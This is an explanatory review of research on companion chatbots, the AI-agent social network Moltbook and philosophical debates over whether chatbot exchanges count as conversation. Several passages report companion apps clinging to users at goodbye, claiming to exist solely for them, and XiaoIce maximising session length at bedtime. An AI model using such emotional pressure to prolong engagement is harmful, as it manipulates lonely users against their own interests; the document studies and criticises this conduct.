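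*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports the largest of these trials, in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and their conversations were personal, impersonal or on any subject they liked. The voices at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent.

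People who used ChatGPT more each day were also lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. This is the most worrying result and the hardest to interpret. The researchers assigned voices and topics at random, but participants largely chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have caused heavy use. Fabes and colleagues note that people who already trusted the chatbot, or felt socially drawn to it, became more dependent. De Freitas adds that the trial had no group without AI, so it can compare ways of using ChatGPT but cannot show whether any of them is better than not using it.

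*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being because people spend less time with other people. That explanation is plausible, but people whose well-being is falling may also withdraw from others and turn to an app. The International AI Safety Report lists some studies that found more loneliness, some that found less and some that found no measurable effect, and concludes that the effect seems to depend on the user, the design and the pattern of use.

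A companion chatbot may both comfort and harm the same person. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, participants expressed dependence after confiding in a companion and receiving support. One felt sad about confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". The companion may have eased her loneliness for an evening while also reminding her of it.

People come to a companion for comfort, but De Freitas proposes that they also become dependent on it when it seems to be in distress, because having somebody to look after makes leaving harder. The plea "I need you" in his own experiment offers little support for this. It kept people for the shortest time of any tactic, and guilt did not explain why they stayed. He predicts a stronger effect among people who are already attached, whereas the participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes. Chen and Hiniker's interviews make that prediction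 believable, but an experiment with attached users would test it much better.

Companion chatbots can relieve loneliness for a while, and for some people this matters a great deal. In one survey that De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from suicide. No trial has yet shown that companions have a lasting benefit over ordinary human contact, or that they make most users lonelier.

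### Whether the friendship is mutual

In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, the philosopher John Danaher (2019) argues that people could be friends with robots even in Aristotle's most demanding sense, in which each friend wishes the other well for the other's own sake. People can't look into a friend's mind to check for good will, so they infer it from how the friend consistently behaves. If a robot consistently behaved in the same way, it would be arbitrary to accept this evidence from a person but not from the robot.

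The word "consistently" makes this a demanding standard. A companion may seem devoted to a user who sees only their own conversations, but its behaviour towards other users also counts. The farewell study collected 200 goodbyes from each app. In one, after four messages, the companion told the user that it existed solely for them. A person who said this to new acquaintances and objected when they tried to leave would not convince anyone of their good will. The findings therefore count against mutual concern by Danaher's own standard, whether or not the apps have an inner life.

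A defender of robot friendship could reply that real friends cling too, and are still friends. That is true if they have shown concern in other ways, but most of the apps give little other evidence of concern, since the comfort they offer also keeps people talking.

Danaher's premise also leaves out evidence that people have about machines but not about each other. XiaoIce's developers wrote down what they were trying to maximise, which was turns per session. The importance of such a target is easy to exaggerate, because human friendliness presumably evolved for reasons unrelated to anyone's happiness. A target matters when it predicts what a system will do once the target conflicts with the user's good. At bedtime, prolonging a conversation conflicts with the user's need for sleep, and XiaoIce's behaviour in the singing example was consistent with its target.

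Mutual concern also requires that each friend can do the other some good. In one of Zhou and colleagues' sample conversations, a man who has been talking to XiaoIce for seven weeks tells it not to stay up too late. XiaoIce answers that he should go to bed first, and that it will play with its phone for a while. His concern is genuine, but XiaoIce doesn't sleep, so his advice can't help it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes designs that foster a "one-sided sense of friendship, reciprocity, and care", which fits this exchange. De Freitas counts companions as reciprocal, but only in the sense that they can respond to what a person does, which is also true of a shop assistant.

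The inequality between user and companion is a weaker objection to calling them friends. Danaher observes that human friends are seldom equal in every respect, and plenty of good friendships survive large differences in money, age or power. Users do have control that no friend would tolerate, since they can often choose a companion's looks, voice and history, and can delete it. But the inequality between the user and the company may be more serious, because the company can change the companion overnight, as Replika's users discovered.

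The objection about freedom to leave is more fundamental, and it applies to both the chatbot and the user. A friend's company is partly a sign of affection because the friend could be elsewhere. When the man who worried about XiaoIce's sleep remarked that it always answered within seconds, it replied, "For you, I'd like to do everything." But XiaoIce could not choose to ignore him. If a system answers everyone whether or not it cares about them, its answers are not evidence that it cares. Users, for their part, should be able to leave a friend for the night without a scene, but about a third of goodbyes to Replika led to one.

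Flourish let users leave without complaint every time, which makes its conduct more like a good friend's than PolyBuzz's was. This is limited evidence of genuine sociability, because a cash machine does the same. A companion would provide stronger evidence if it told a lonely user to ring his sister, even though this shortened the conversation, and did so reliably with users its developers had never tested. Zhou and colleagues described similar behavior in XiaoIce, which they wrote could suggest going to bed to a user who started a long conversation at two in the morning.

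## Moltbook, a social network of AI agents

People supply much of what makes a companion chatbot seem like a friend, but on Moltbook, at least in principle, only AI agents take part in the conversation. These agents are language models connected to programs that let them act, for example by fetching a web page or publishing a post. People set them up and can read what they write. As on Reddit, the agents post in communities devoted to different subjects, comment, reply to each other's comments and vote. The site opened in late January 2026, and Meta bought it in March.

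Within days, agents were discussing their own consciousness and had apparently founded a religion, Crustafarianism, with a lobster god. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, quotes Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, who called the site "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen. The screenshots that spread this impression rarely showed what had prompted an agent to post or whether another agent had replied.

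### How an agent comes to post

The usual route onto the site is OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs continuously on its owner's computer and passes tasks to a language model. It has a scheduler called the heartbeat. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to work out how the heartbeat leads to a post:

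1. The owner installs a file that explains Moltbook to the agent, and confirms the registration by e-mail and with a post on X.
2. The file tells the agent to add a Moltbook check to its list of recurring tasks.
3. When a check is due, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server. Checks came every four hours at first, and every 30 minutes from 5 February.
4. The model works through the checklist, which sends it to the feed of recent posts and suggests commenting or writing a post of its own.

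The instructions add that communities need participation and that the agent should "be the friend who shows up". Owners also write their own files. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), these can set an agent's beliefs, personality, subjects and posting rules, though some owners specify much less than others.

An owner may therefore be asleep when the agent publishes a post that nobody asked for. The post still isn't spontaneous, because a timer started the model, a checklist directed it to the site, and the subject may have come from the owner's file. The model chooses the wording and has some control over whether to write and whom to answer. Meta's assistant had less control under the one-hour rule for parents' groups.

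The checklist seems to have had a large effect on how much agents wrote. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote it and told agents not to post just because time had passed. Daily posts fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616. The comparison covers only four days after the change, and Moltbook altered other instructions at the same time. But the new line should have made little difference if most agents had been posting because they had something to say.

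### Whether anyone answers

Three studies measured how often agents returned each other's replies. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covered the first three and a half days, *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covered nine days, and a study by Zerhoudi and colleagues covered 40 days.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Agents | Comments | Reciprocity | Deepest thread |
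|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 6,159 | 115,031 | 19.7% | 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January–5 February | 27,269 | 345,580 | 4.1% | 4 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | About 120,000 | 6.7 million | 3.3% | 47 |

Zerhoudi and colleagues cite reciprocity of 30 to 60% for human online communities. They also cite 22% for Twitter, but that figure measures reciprocity in follows, so it is a poor comparison for replies.

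Holtz's figure is about six times that of Zerhoudi and colleagues, and a difference in definition does not explain this. When two agents reply to each other, they form one pair but two links, one in each direction. Holtz counted links, and the network had 70,145 of them between 63,246 pairs. This means 6,899 pairs were mutual, and their 13,798 links make up 19.7% of the total. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 18,855 mutual pairs among 1,151,825 links, which gives 3.3% by the same method. Counting pairs instead lowers the figures to 10.9% and 1.7%, but the first is still about six times the second.

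The site's growth is a more likely explanation, although none of these studies tests it. Holtz's data end on the morning of 31 January, when the site was small and 94.6% of posts received a comment. Most of the fall in reciprocity had happened by 5 February, after a rush of new accounts. Many of these soon went silent and so did not reply to later comments. Ning Li also found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the first two weeks. An account that comments on posts by 10,000 strangers adds 10,000 links, most of which will stay one-way.

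Agents did return contact more often than they would have by chance. If the links in the largest study had joined its 120,000 agents at random, fewer than one in 10,000 would have been returned. This baseline is crude because busy accounts are bound to contact each other sometimes, but it suggests that reciprocity on Moltbook was low but not absent.

The studies also report different maximum depths for conversations. Zhang and colleagues reported a maximum of 4, but they counted a direct reply to a post as depth 0, so their figure is equivalent to Holtz's 5. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected data for longer, went back to 7,243 busy posts to retrieve every level of their threads, and found one thread that reached a depth of 47. Agents could therefore go deeper than the earlier studies found, but they very rarely did. In 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and only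 0.5% reached a third level.

Larger discussions were less flat. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), only 13.2% of discussions with at least 25 comments consisted entirely of direct replies to the post. Their median depth was still only 3, and they grew wider rather than deeper as comments accumulated. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) compared five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities on similar subjects. On Moltbook, 6.4% of comments answered another comment, compared with 66.3% on Reddit.

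In 91.4% of the Moltbook threads that received comments, the agent that wrote the post never commented. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that 91.4% of authors never returned to their threads, but the figure counts threads, so an agent with a thousand posts counts a thousand times as much as an agent with one. Agents took part in 8.6% of their own threads, compared with roughly 30 to 40% for authors on Reddit. An agent that announced a discovery and ignored every question about it would fail the test of returned contact, however friendly the announcement.

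Moltbook was only weeks old in these studies, and habits on a new site may take time to form. To allow for this, *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compares Moltbook up to 31 July 2026 with Reddit in the first half of 2008, just after Reddit let its users create communities. The Moltbook data contain 17.7 million comments and the Reddit data 3.1 million.

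The researchers classified every group of three connected users by who had commented on whom. Groups in which one agent comments on two others and gets no comment from either were more common on Moltbook. Most of the other patterns were more common on Reddit, including those in which two users answered each other. Of Moltbook's 183,565 active accounts, 45,507, or about a quarter, ever wrote a comment, compared with 41% of Reddit's.

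Accounts on Moltbook were also short-lived. Tens of thousands lasted less than two weeks, but only hundreds lasted three months or more. On Reddit, the people who stayed longest were especially active, which suggests growing attachment to the site. Moltbook did not become more like early Reddit simply by getting older. Its communities drifted further from the subjects in their names as the months passed, while Reddit's stayed fairly close to theirs.

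### What the comments respond to

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the first comment on a Moltbook post arrived after a median of 55 seconds. They used a language model trained on public debates and social media to classify how comments related to the posts they answered. The model classified 64.6% of comment-post pairs as having no argumentative connection, 34.2% as supporting one another, 1.3% as one restating the other, and 0.01% as conflicting.

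The 64.6% may include comments that were on topic. A sympathetic question about a broken boiler responds to the news but neither supports nor disputes it, so it would probably count as having no connection. Much human small talk would also count as unconnected, because people rarely use it to argue.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that comments and the posts they replied to had 3.2% of their combined vocabulary in common. Their measure divides the number of different words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. If a comment has 20 different words and the post has 100, the result cannot exceed 20%, even if every word in the comment also appears in the post. Without the same measurement for human comments, it is hard to tell how low 3.2% is.

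Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, found that comments were closer in meaning to the posts they replied to than to randomly chosen posts, which suggests that agents did respond to what they read, if loosely. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports that agents often turned a discussion towards AI identity, whereas people on Reddit responded to particular cultural or personal situations.

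Some comments were not written for a particular recipient. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact copies of another. One comment that seems to express a personal reaction, beginning "this hits different. i've been thinking about this exact", appeared 1,557 times.

### Interaction without influence

Socialization, unlike sociability, is the effect a group has on its members. A newcomer to a club, for example, picks up its jokes and learns which subjects to avoid. Li, Li and Zhou looked for a similar process on Moltbook in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). They defined AI socialization as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction in an AI-only society, beyond the agent's own drift and the effect of outside events.

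The study covered 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments, from the site's launch to 8 February. The researchers converted each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts with similar meanings had similar lists. They could then measure whether an agent's posts moved closer in meaning to something else over time, and they looked for influence in several ways.

*Drift towards the group.* For each agent with at least ten posts, the paper compared the average of the earlier half of the agent's posts with the average of the later half. Most agents changed modestly and in different directions. They were as likely to move away from the site's average post as towards it.

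*Response to votes.* The researchers took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the three highest-scoring and the three lowest-scoring. If the agent learned from votes, its next ten posts should be closer to the popular ones and further from the unpopular ones. They added these two movements, then repeated the calculation with the votes shuffled at random. The real and shuffled results were almost the same.

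*Response to a conversation.* When an agent commented on a post, they compared its previous 20 posts and its next 20 with the post it had commented on:

influence = average similarity afterwards − average similarity before

Suppose an agent comments on a post about boilers, and the similarity of its own posts to that one rises from 0.20 to 0.26, an influence of 0.06. If their similarity to a random post from the same day also rises by 0.06, the agent may simply be following a subject that everyone is discussing. The actual results centred on zero and largely overlapped with those for random posts.

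To test for shared knowledge, the researchers published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential members or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, and the comments on five of these referred to particular accounts or posts. The references were valid on only one post, and even there the agents recommended different things.

Li and colleagues call the overall result "interaction without influence". Moltbook's agents therefore appear to fail the fourth test of sociability, whether a system changes through contact. But the study's tests were demanding. They compared agents with chance rather than with people, and a person who comments on a friend's post does not usually write their next 20 posts about the same topic. They also measured only posts, so they would miss an agent that adapted to its partner within a thread.

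Agents could learn little from the votes, so ignoring them is not necessarily antisocial. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 53.9% of posts received no upvotes, and neither a post's length nor the presence of a link did much to predict how many it got. The time span was also short. An agent that posted at every four-hourly check would need almost a week to write 20 posts before a comment and 20 after it, so this test must have relied heavily on unusually busy accounts.

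A longer study, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026), followed 30,076 regularly active agents in data running to 15 June. Over the weeks, each agent's output became less varied, and agents became slightly more like each other. Li and colleagues had found no such convergence after the first few days.

Agents can converge without influencing each other, however, because those built on the same few models may fall into the same habits independently. Lai and colleagues also interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. The owners of the more original agents tended to give them distinctive material and to revise it when the output became repetitive. Some of the clearest signs of responsiveness on Moltbook may therefore come from an agent's contact with its owner off the site.

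### People, puppets and tokens

All these figures describe accounts, and an account may not be an independent agent. People could tell their agents what to post, and for a time a flaw let them post under any agent's name. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that it is hard to tell from public posts how far agents make their own decisions.

Ning Li used timing to try to distinguish autonomous agents from those influenced by people. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals unless a person interrupts it. Li measured this regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their average. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li took as a sign of human influence. None of six widely reported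 phenomena, such as the claims of consciousness and the lobster religion, began with a clearly autonomous account.

The method probably undercounts autonomous agents. An agent that checks the site exactly every four hours and posts on a random 10% of its visits would have a coefficient of √(1 − 0.1), or about 0.95, even though no person is involved. To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three quarters of its visits. The method is therefore most likely to classify agents as autonomous when they are least selective about when to post.

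Zerhoudi and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from irregular timing. They found it in 99 of the 100 busiest agents that were still active, but these agents typically acted again within four minutes, in bursts too fast for a person. Both people and scripts can act at irregular intervals, so irregular timing alone doesn't show which is responsible.

Ning Li found some independent support in a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts with irregular timing dominated the first six hours after the restart. This shows that many of them had attentive owners, but an owner who quickly reconnects an agent does not necessarily write its posts.

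Human involvement casts serious doubt on the more dramatic stories about Moltbook, but less on the finding that agents rarely formed relationships. Ning Li reports that even the autonomous agents returned contact 23 times less often than members of human networks do. People who steered their agents should, if anything, have made them more responsive.

Puppet accounts, where one owner runs many agents, are harder to discount. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names, duplicate posts or simultaneous activity, in 13.7% of agents. One operation posted the same text 2,411 times under 136 names. Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that there were "no bot farms", because almost all of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents controlled a single agent. But a separate X account is weak evidence of a separate owner, since one person can open many of them,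 and 71.1% of those linked to agents had neither a picture nor a description.

The text posted under 136 names was a command for claiming digital tokens. Ayan found that 62.8% of 2.19 million posts over 61 days were token commands or similar transactions, and that very few agents wrote both these and ordinary prose. Only 8.2% of the transactional posts received a comment, compared with 61.3% of the prose posts. Transactions don't call for replies, so counting them as conversation makes the site look less sociable than the part where agents wrote prose.

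Ayan argues that threads look deeper and reciprocity higher once the transactions are removed. But the transactions can explain only a little of the post authors' absence from their own threads. By Ayan's figures, about 18% of the posts with comments were transactions. Even if the author was missing from every one of those threads, removing them would lower the share of threads without their author only from 91.4% to about 89.5%. Much of the fall in reciprocity also came before 9 February, when transactions peaked at 96% of all posts.

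### Memory and the missing step

An agent cannot renew an acquaintance it has no record of, and researchers disagree about whether Moltbook's agents have memory that persists between sessions. Zerhoudi and colleagues say they do not, but Li and colleagues list memory among the agents' features, and *When Agents Talk* describes a memory file that gives an agent continuity. What an agent remembers probably depends largely on what its owner sets up and what the agent writes down. An agent that keeps notes on its tasks may still have no record of who replied to its posts.

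If most agents lacked such notes, the findings are weak evidence about whether language models could form lasting relationships. They show only that thousands of them did not do so on this site. It would be unfair to call a person with severe amnesia unsociable for failing to greet last week's visitor. The comparison is limited, though, because such a person may still enjoy the visit. Forgetting also would not explain why agents so rarely replied within a thread, where they could read the earlier comments.

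The checklist may also explain this. Until around 1 March, it had no step telling agents to look for replies to their own posts. The new version made answering those replies the first priority. Zerhoudi and colleagues had argued that agents do what is on the checklist and ignore friendly advice elsewhere. Upvoting partly fits this pattern. The instructions had long recommended it, but the share of comments with upvotes rose only when it became an explicit step, and only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

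Replies to comments do not fit this pattern. Authors took part in 13.1% of threads before the new checklist and 12.7% afterwards. Four days may have been too short for a change to appear, or the models may have had a stronger tendency to move on to the next post. Di Ciocco and colleagues' data cover a longer period but do not settle the question, because their analysis of who answered whom combines the months before and after the change.

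If replies had doubled, the result would also have been ambiguous, because Moltbook would have become more conversational but the agents would have been following an instruction to answer. Testing whether they were disposed to reply without it would require removing the step and seeing whether they kept returning to partners they had met.

### A simulated town and shared conventions

Experiments with smaller groups have produced more encouraging results. In *Generative agents* (2023), Park, O'Brien and colleagues placed 25 agents in a simulated town. Each agent had a biography, planned its day and kept a record of what it had seen and heard. When an agent had to act, the program retrieved relevant memories from this record. The researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over the next two simulated days, agents passed on invitations, made new acquaintances and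 arranged to arrive together.

The researchers supplied the idea for the party, but not the conversations that spread it. These agents returned contact and changed through it more than most of Moltbook's agents did. An invitation heard in the morning could affect where an agent went later, which is a clear case of uptake. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) cites larger simulations in which agents gathered into groups of similar members and reinforced each other's opinions.

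*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports a more controlled experiment. Two models from a group each choose a name from the same list without seeing the other's choice. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. New pairs then play, and each model sees only the results of its own recent rounds.

At first, the choices vary. When two partners choose the same name, each becomes more likely to choose it again, so their next partners are more likely to encounter and adopt it. Small differences grow this way until the whole group uses the same name, although no model has access to the whole group's choices. Groups could also develop a strong preference for a name when the individual models had none, and a committed minority could switch the group to another name.

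This is the kind of influence that Li and colleagues did not find on Moltbook. It shows that language models can change through contact with each other without further training. But the models in this case met repeatedly, remembered the results and gained something by agreeing. An agent on Moltbook faced a feed full of strangers, might have no record of them, and lost nothing by ignoring them all.

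The convention experiments show less about whether models seek company, since the researchers chose the pairs and set the points. Two navigation programs could converge on the same side of the road without any wish to meet. The town is a better test, because its agents could decide to stop and talk when they met. But the researchers had already given them biographies with families, neighbours and jobs, so their sociable behaviour began with characters written as sociable.

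## Whether a simulated conversation is a conversation

The agents in the simulated town invited each other to a party and turned up together. Someone could read everything they wrote and still doubt that they had ever had a conversation. Philosophers also disagree about whether exchanges between a machine and a person are conversations.

Suppose Nadia tells her assistant on Monday that she has a job interview on Thursday and is dreading it. The program stores a note. On Thursday evening, a scheduler runs the model with the note in its context, and Nadia gets a message on her phone asking, "How did your interview go?" She has not written to the assistant since Monday, and she never asked it to follow up.

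The message is harder to dismiss than a routine question about someone's day because it follows up on something Nadia said, arrives when a friend might well ask, and would make no sense to most other people.

### A storm that wets nobody

A weather model can simulate a storm without producing any rain. The simplest sceptical view is that Nadia's assistant has likewise reproduced a friend's question without anyone asking it.

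The best-known argument for this view is John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980. In this thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese is alone in a room with a rulebook that matches incoming Chinese characters to outgoing ones. Readers outside find the answers sensible, but the person inside has no idea what they mean. Searle concluded that following rules about symbols is not enough to understand them.

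In 2020, Bender and Koller made a related argument about language models. They distinguished the form of language from its meaning, which they explained in terms of what speakers intend to communicate. On their view, a model trained only on text learns that "How did your interview go?" tends to follow news of an interview, but not what people want when they ask it.

The two arguments face different objections. Nothing the assistant wrote to Nadia counts against Searle's argument, because the person in the room could have produced the same words from the rulebook. A critic has to argue instead that the person, rules and paper together might understand something that the person alone does not. Bender and Koller's argument depends on how the system learned, so training on more than text would weaken it. Agüera y Arcas (2022) noted in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* that researchers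 were already training models on text combined with images, sound and video.

The word "simulation" also has two meanings, which Christophe Denis distinguishes in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, following the philosopher Stéphane Chauvier. Subjective simulation is pretence, such as feigning illness. In objective simulation, a device reproduces selected features of a process, as a weather model does. A colleague who asks about Nadia's interview without caring about the answer is pretending. When the assistant asks, it is probably not pretending, because pretence requires knowing that one is putting on an appearance. People who call its question fake may therefore be accusing it of an insincerity it isn't capable of.

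### A computer that really multiplies

Denis compares conversation to multiplication, which a computer really performs, and not to a storm. Chess is another of his examples, since a chess program makes real moves in a real game. He lists five features of conversation:

- somebody is addressed
- what is said is relevant to the context
- each contribution takes up earlier ones
- the parties gradually build up a shared subject
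- either party can change the direction of the exchange

Nadia's message has the first three features, if Monday's exchange counts as context. The other two depend on what happens next. Suppose she answers that the interviewer kept returning to a gap in her CV. The assistant asks which gap, she explains, and the assistant suggests a better way to describe it. They now have a subject that neither had mentioned on Monday. If she writes that she would rather not discuss it and the assistant drops the subject, she has changed the direction of the exchange.

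By this standard, the message alone is only an opening. If the assistant sent "Great! Good luck with the next steps" whatever Nadia replied, that would count against Denis's view of this case. She could test this by sending different replies.

The effect on Nadia would not by itself make the exchange a conversation. Denis discusses Jacques Lacan's account of a child in front of a mirror, in which the reflection changes how the child thinks of itself but is not another person. A book can also change a reader's mind, but it stays the same when the reader objects, whereas the assistant's next message can depend on the objection.

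Connolly's *Conversations with Chatbots* starts from an even simpler definition of conversation, in which the parties take turns, use a shared language and mostly make sense, with each turn related to earlier ones. Older chatbots could take turns and use the language, but they soon became repetitive or nonsensical. Language models do much better, which poses a problem for theories of how conversation works.

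Suppose an assistant asks Nadia how an event went, and she answers, "Well, the biscuits were nice." She has hinted that nothing else was. Grice called such a hint an implicature, and on his account it works because the hearer figures out what the speaker must believe, and the speaker expects this. Connolly sees no good reason to credit chatbots with beliefs or intentions, yet they can handle some implicatures. If the assistant replies, "Oh no, that bad?", there are three possibilities. Grice may have described only one way of understanding a hint, the assistant may have something that functions as a belief, or it may have produced a suitable reply without understanding the hint.

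Connolly denies that chatbots have beliefs because one can explain their output entirely as calculations of probability. This argument is weaker than it looks, because one could in principle explain Nadia's remark about the biscuits entirely through the activity of her nerve cells. Connolly acknowledges that the argument may beg the question against theories that treat the mind as a kind of computation. Agüera y Arcas recalls the computing pioneer Max Newman's comparison to someone who, looking closely enough at the mosaics of Ravenna, might say that they were not pictures, only coloured stones and cement.

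### How far the comparison with arithmetic goes

For some parts of a conversation, saying the right words is enough, just as a calculator that displays 56 has finished multiplying 7 by 8. If Nadia mentions something on Monday, anyone can check whether Thursday's message follows up on it. But people also do things in conversation that take more than saying the right words. Similarly, a chess program can lose a game, but someone else has to pay any bet on it.

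The philosopher Robert Brandom built a theory of language around such obligations in *Making It Explicit* (1994). *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) explains that, in this theory, to assert something is to take on a commitment, and other people keep track of what follows from it and whether the speaker is entitled to it. Brandom calls this scorekeeping. If Nadia tells her sister that the interview went well, she also commits herself to the claim that she didn't walk out halfway through. Her sister may ask why she thinks it went well, and will object if the story changes tomorrow.

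A question involves fewer commitments than an assertion. "How did your interview go?" takes for granted that the interview has happened, and it normally implies that the person asking wants to know. If Nadia replies that the interview is now on Friday, the assistant can correct the note and ask again then. A friend who asks and then looks at his phone while she answers hasn't shown the interest his question implied. He has let her down, and she can tell him so. If the assistant asks and its program discards the answer, it is much less clear that the assistant has let anyone down.

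Denis accepts this difference. He separates interactional reciprocity, in which each party's contributions affect the other's, from normative reciprocity, in which each party is responsible for what it says. He claims only interactional reciprocity for chatbots, which is all the comparison with arithmetic supports.

Fenoglio questions whether a machine even does arithmetic. Drawing on Wittgenstein, he argues that it can match the patterns of addition without following the rule. For example, a three-digit mechanical counter goes from 999 to 000. That is the wrong answer to 999 + 1 if people are using the counter to add, but the right one if they are counting positions on a wheel with a thousand teeth. The gears don't determine which rule the counter ought to follow. Fenoglio, like Saul Kripke in his reading of Wittgenstein, holds that correctness depends on a shared practice in which people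 can challenge and correct each other.

"Multiplying" therefore has a weak sense, which requires only reliably displaying the right product, and a strong sense, which also requires being answerable for the result. A calculator multiplies in the weak sense, and that is enough for a shopkeeper adding up a bill. An examiner, however, wants the pupil to be answerable for the result. Denis's comparison holds for the weak sense, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks conversation, like an exam, requires the strong one.

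### Communication with one accountable party

Fenoglio does not conclude that Nadia's exchange with the assistant is an illusion. He follows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that communication is complete when the receiver understands an utterance as an utterance, whatever went on inside the sender. By that standard, the assistant's message communicates. But the communication is asymmetric, which Fenoglio defines by three conditions:

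1. Only the receiver enforces standards of correctness.
2. Only people are accountable for what the system produces.
3. An output has standing only if people take it up.

If Nadia never reads the message, it has no standing in the conversation. If she reads it and dismisses it, it counts as a conversational move that she rejected. If she has missed the interview because of a death in the family and the message then arrives and hurts her, the people who designed and deployed the assistant are responsible.

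The same reasoning applies to exchanges that involve no people. Groups of language models can settle on a shared name for something, but Fenoglio regards such conventions as stable patterns that become norms only when people treat them as norms.

Fenoglio insists that the asymmetry does not depend on the system's capabilities. He argues that no behaviour could show that an assistant had taken on a commitment, because a commitment is a position in a practice whose participants assess one another. Any objection therefore has to come from philosophy or from changes in institutions, and he leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

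Toddlers pose a difficulty for Fenoglio's account. A toddler who says "I'll share" can barely keep track of anyone's commitments, but adults treat her promise as a promise, which is partly how she learns to make one. If standing comes from how a community treats a speaker, people might give it to an assistant by treating the assistant the same way. Fenoglio could reply that the toddler minds when others are cross with her and will grow into the practice. This reply is sensible, but it makes standing depend partly on what a speaker can feel or learn, and he had set such capacities aside.

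### Playing along

Nadia answers the message as if it meant something. Yet according to Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, most major theories of meaning imply that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless. He groups the reasons under three headings:

- *Causes.* A word refers to something through a chain of earlier uses, and each speaker may have to repeat the word intentionally.
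- *Intentions.* An utterance has meaning because a speaker wants a hearer to recognise something.
- *Conventions.* A speaker follows a convention only if they could have done otherwise. Driving on the left is a convention, but a heartbeat is not.

Stored notes make the first reason less persuasive. The word "interview" in Thursday's message can be traced to Nadia's use of it on Monday. Mallory himself observes that supporters of this argument seldom explain why a chatbot trained on human writing is no longer connected to the relevant chains. The note does not affect the other two reasons.

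Mallory thinks that even if the message is meaningless, Nadia is usually just playing along when she answers it, not deluded. He uses Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which a prop is an object that determines what people are supposed to imagine. Children playing with a doll, for example, are supposed to imagine that it is a baby. The maker's intentions do not matter, so an actor could use a banana as the dagger that stabs Caesar. Walton imagined cracks in a rock that happened to spell out a story about three bears, which people could enjoy although nobody wrote it. The assistant's message is a prop of this kind. In the game, a considerate character has asked Nadia about her interview, although in reality nobody has.

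People can learn about the real world from such games. Someone who says a town lies on the arch of the Italian boot asks the listener to imagine a boot, but the listener also learns where the town is. Mallory treats pocket calculators the same way. A calculator doesn't understand numerals, and people pretend that it answers their questions. They can rely on it because its display corresponds systematically to the right answers, whereas a Ouija board's letters correspond to nothing useful. If Nadia's assistant reminds her that the interview was at two, she learns something true as long as the note is accurate.

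Mallory applies this to Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked him to leave the room while she typed to ELIZA. If she had believed the program was a person, she would presumably also have believed she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching it off at night. Mallory thinks it more plausible that she was like a theatregoer who cries for a character and would rather not have a colleague watching.

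This suggests a way to show that Mallory was wrong about Nadia. She might send the same reply on Thursday whether she is deluded or playing make-believe, but the rest of what she thinks and does would differ. If she lies awake because she believes the assistant is anxious for news, she is not playing. Mallory accepts that some people are deluded about chatbots but denies that this is normal. His evidence is mostly that mass delusion would be surprising, so a good survey could undermine his view.

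Make-believe fits the case less well in two respects. First, people can usually stop a game when they like, but Agüera y Arcas quotes the psychologist Michael Graziano on ventriloquism, where viewers automatically sense that the puppet is aware of its surroundings and cannot block that impression. Mallory could answer that an impression is not yet a belief. Second, Nadia's part in the exchange is not fictional, so make-believe explains the program's questions better than her answers. When Brutus stabs Caesar on stage, the actor goes home unhurt, but when Nadia describes the gap in her CV, she really has disclosed it and the program may store it.

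### An impression with a designer

A commercial assistant has designers who want users to respond in a particular way, in addition to the players that any game of make-believe needs. In *Artificial Sociality*, Natale and Depounti (2024) use the title term for technologies that create an appearance of social behaviour. Developers gather data on how people behave with each other and apply it to machines that talk. Natale and Depounti describe the result as "social only in the eye of the beholder".

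Their main example is close to Nadia's. Replika sends encouraging messages based on techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, sometimes without a request, which is meant to seem spontaneous. Voice assistants wait for a phrase such as "Hey Siri". The exact time of Nadia's message could also make it seem spontaneous, because a question that arrives at 6.47 seems less automatic than one that always arrives at six o'clock.

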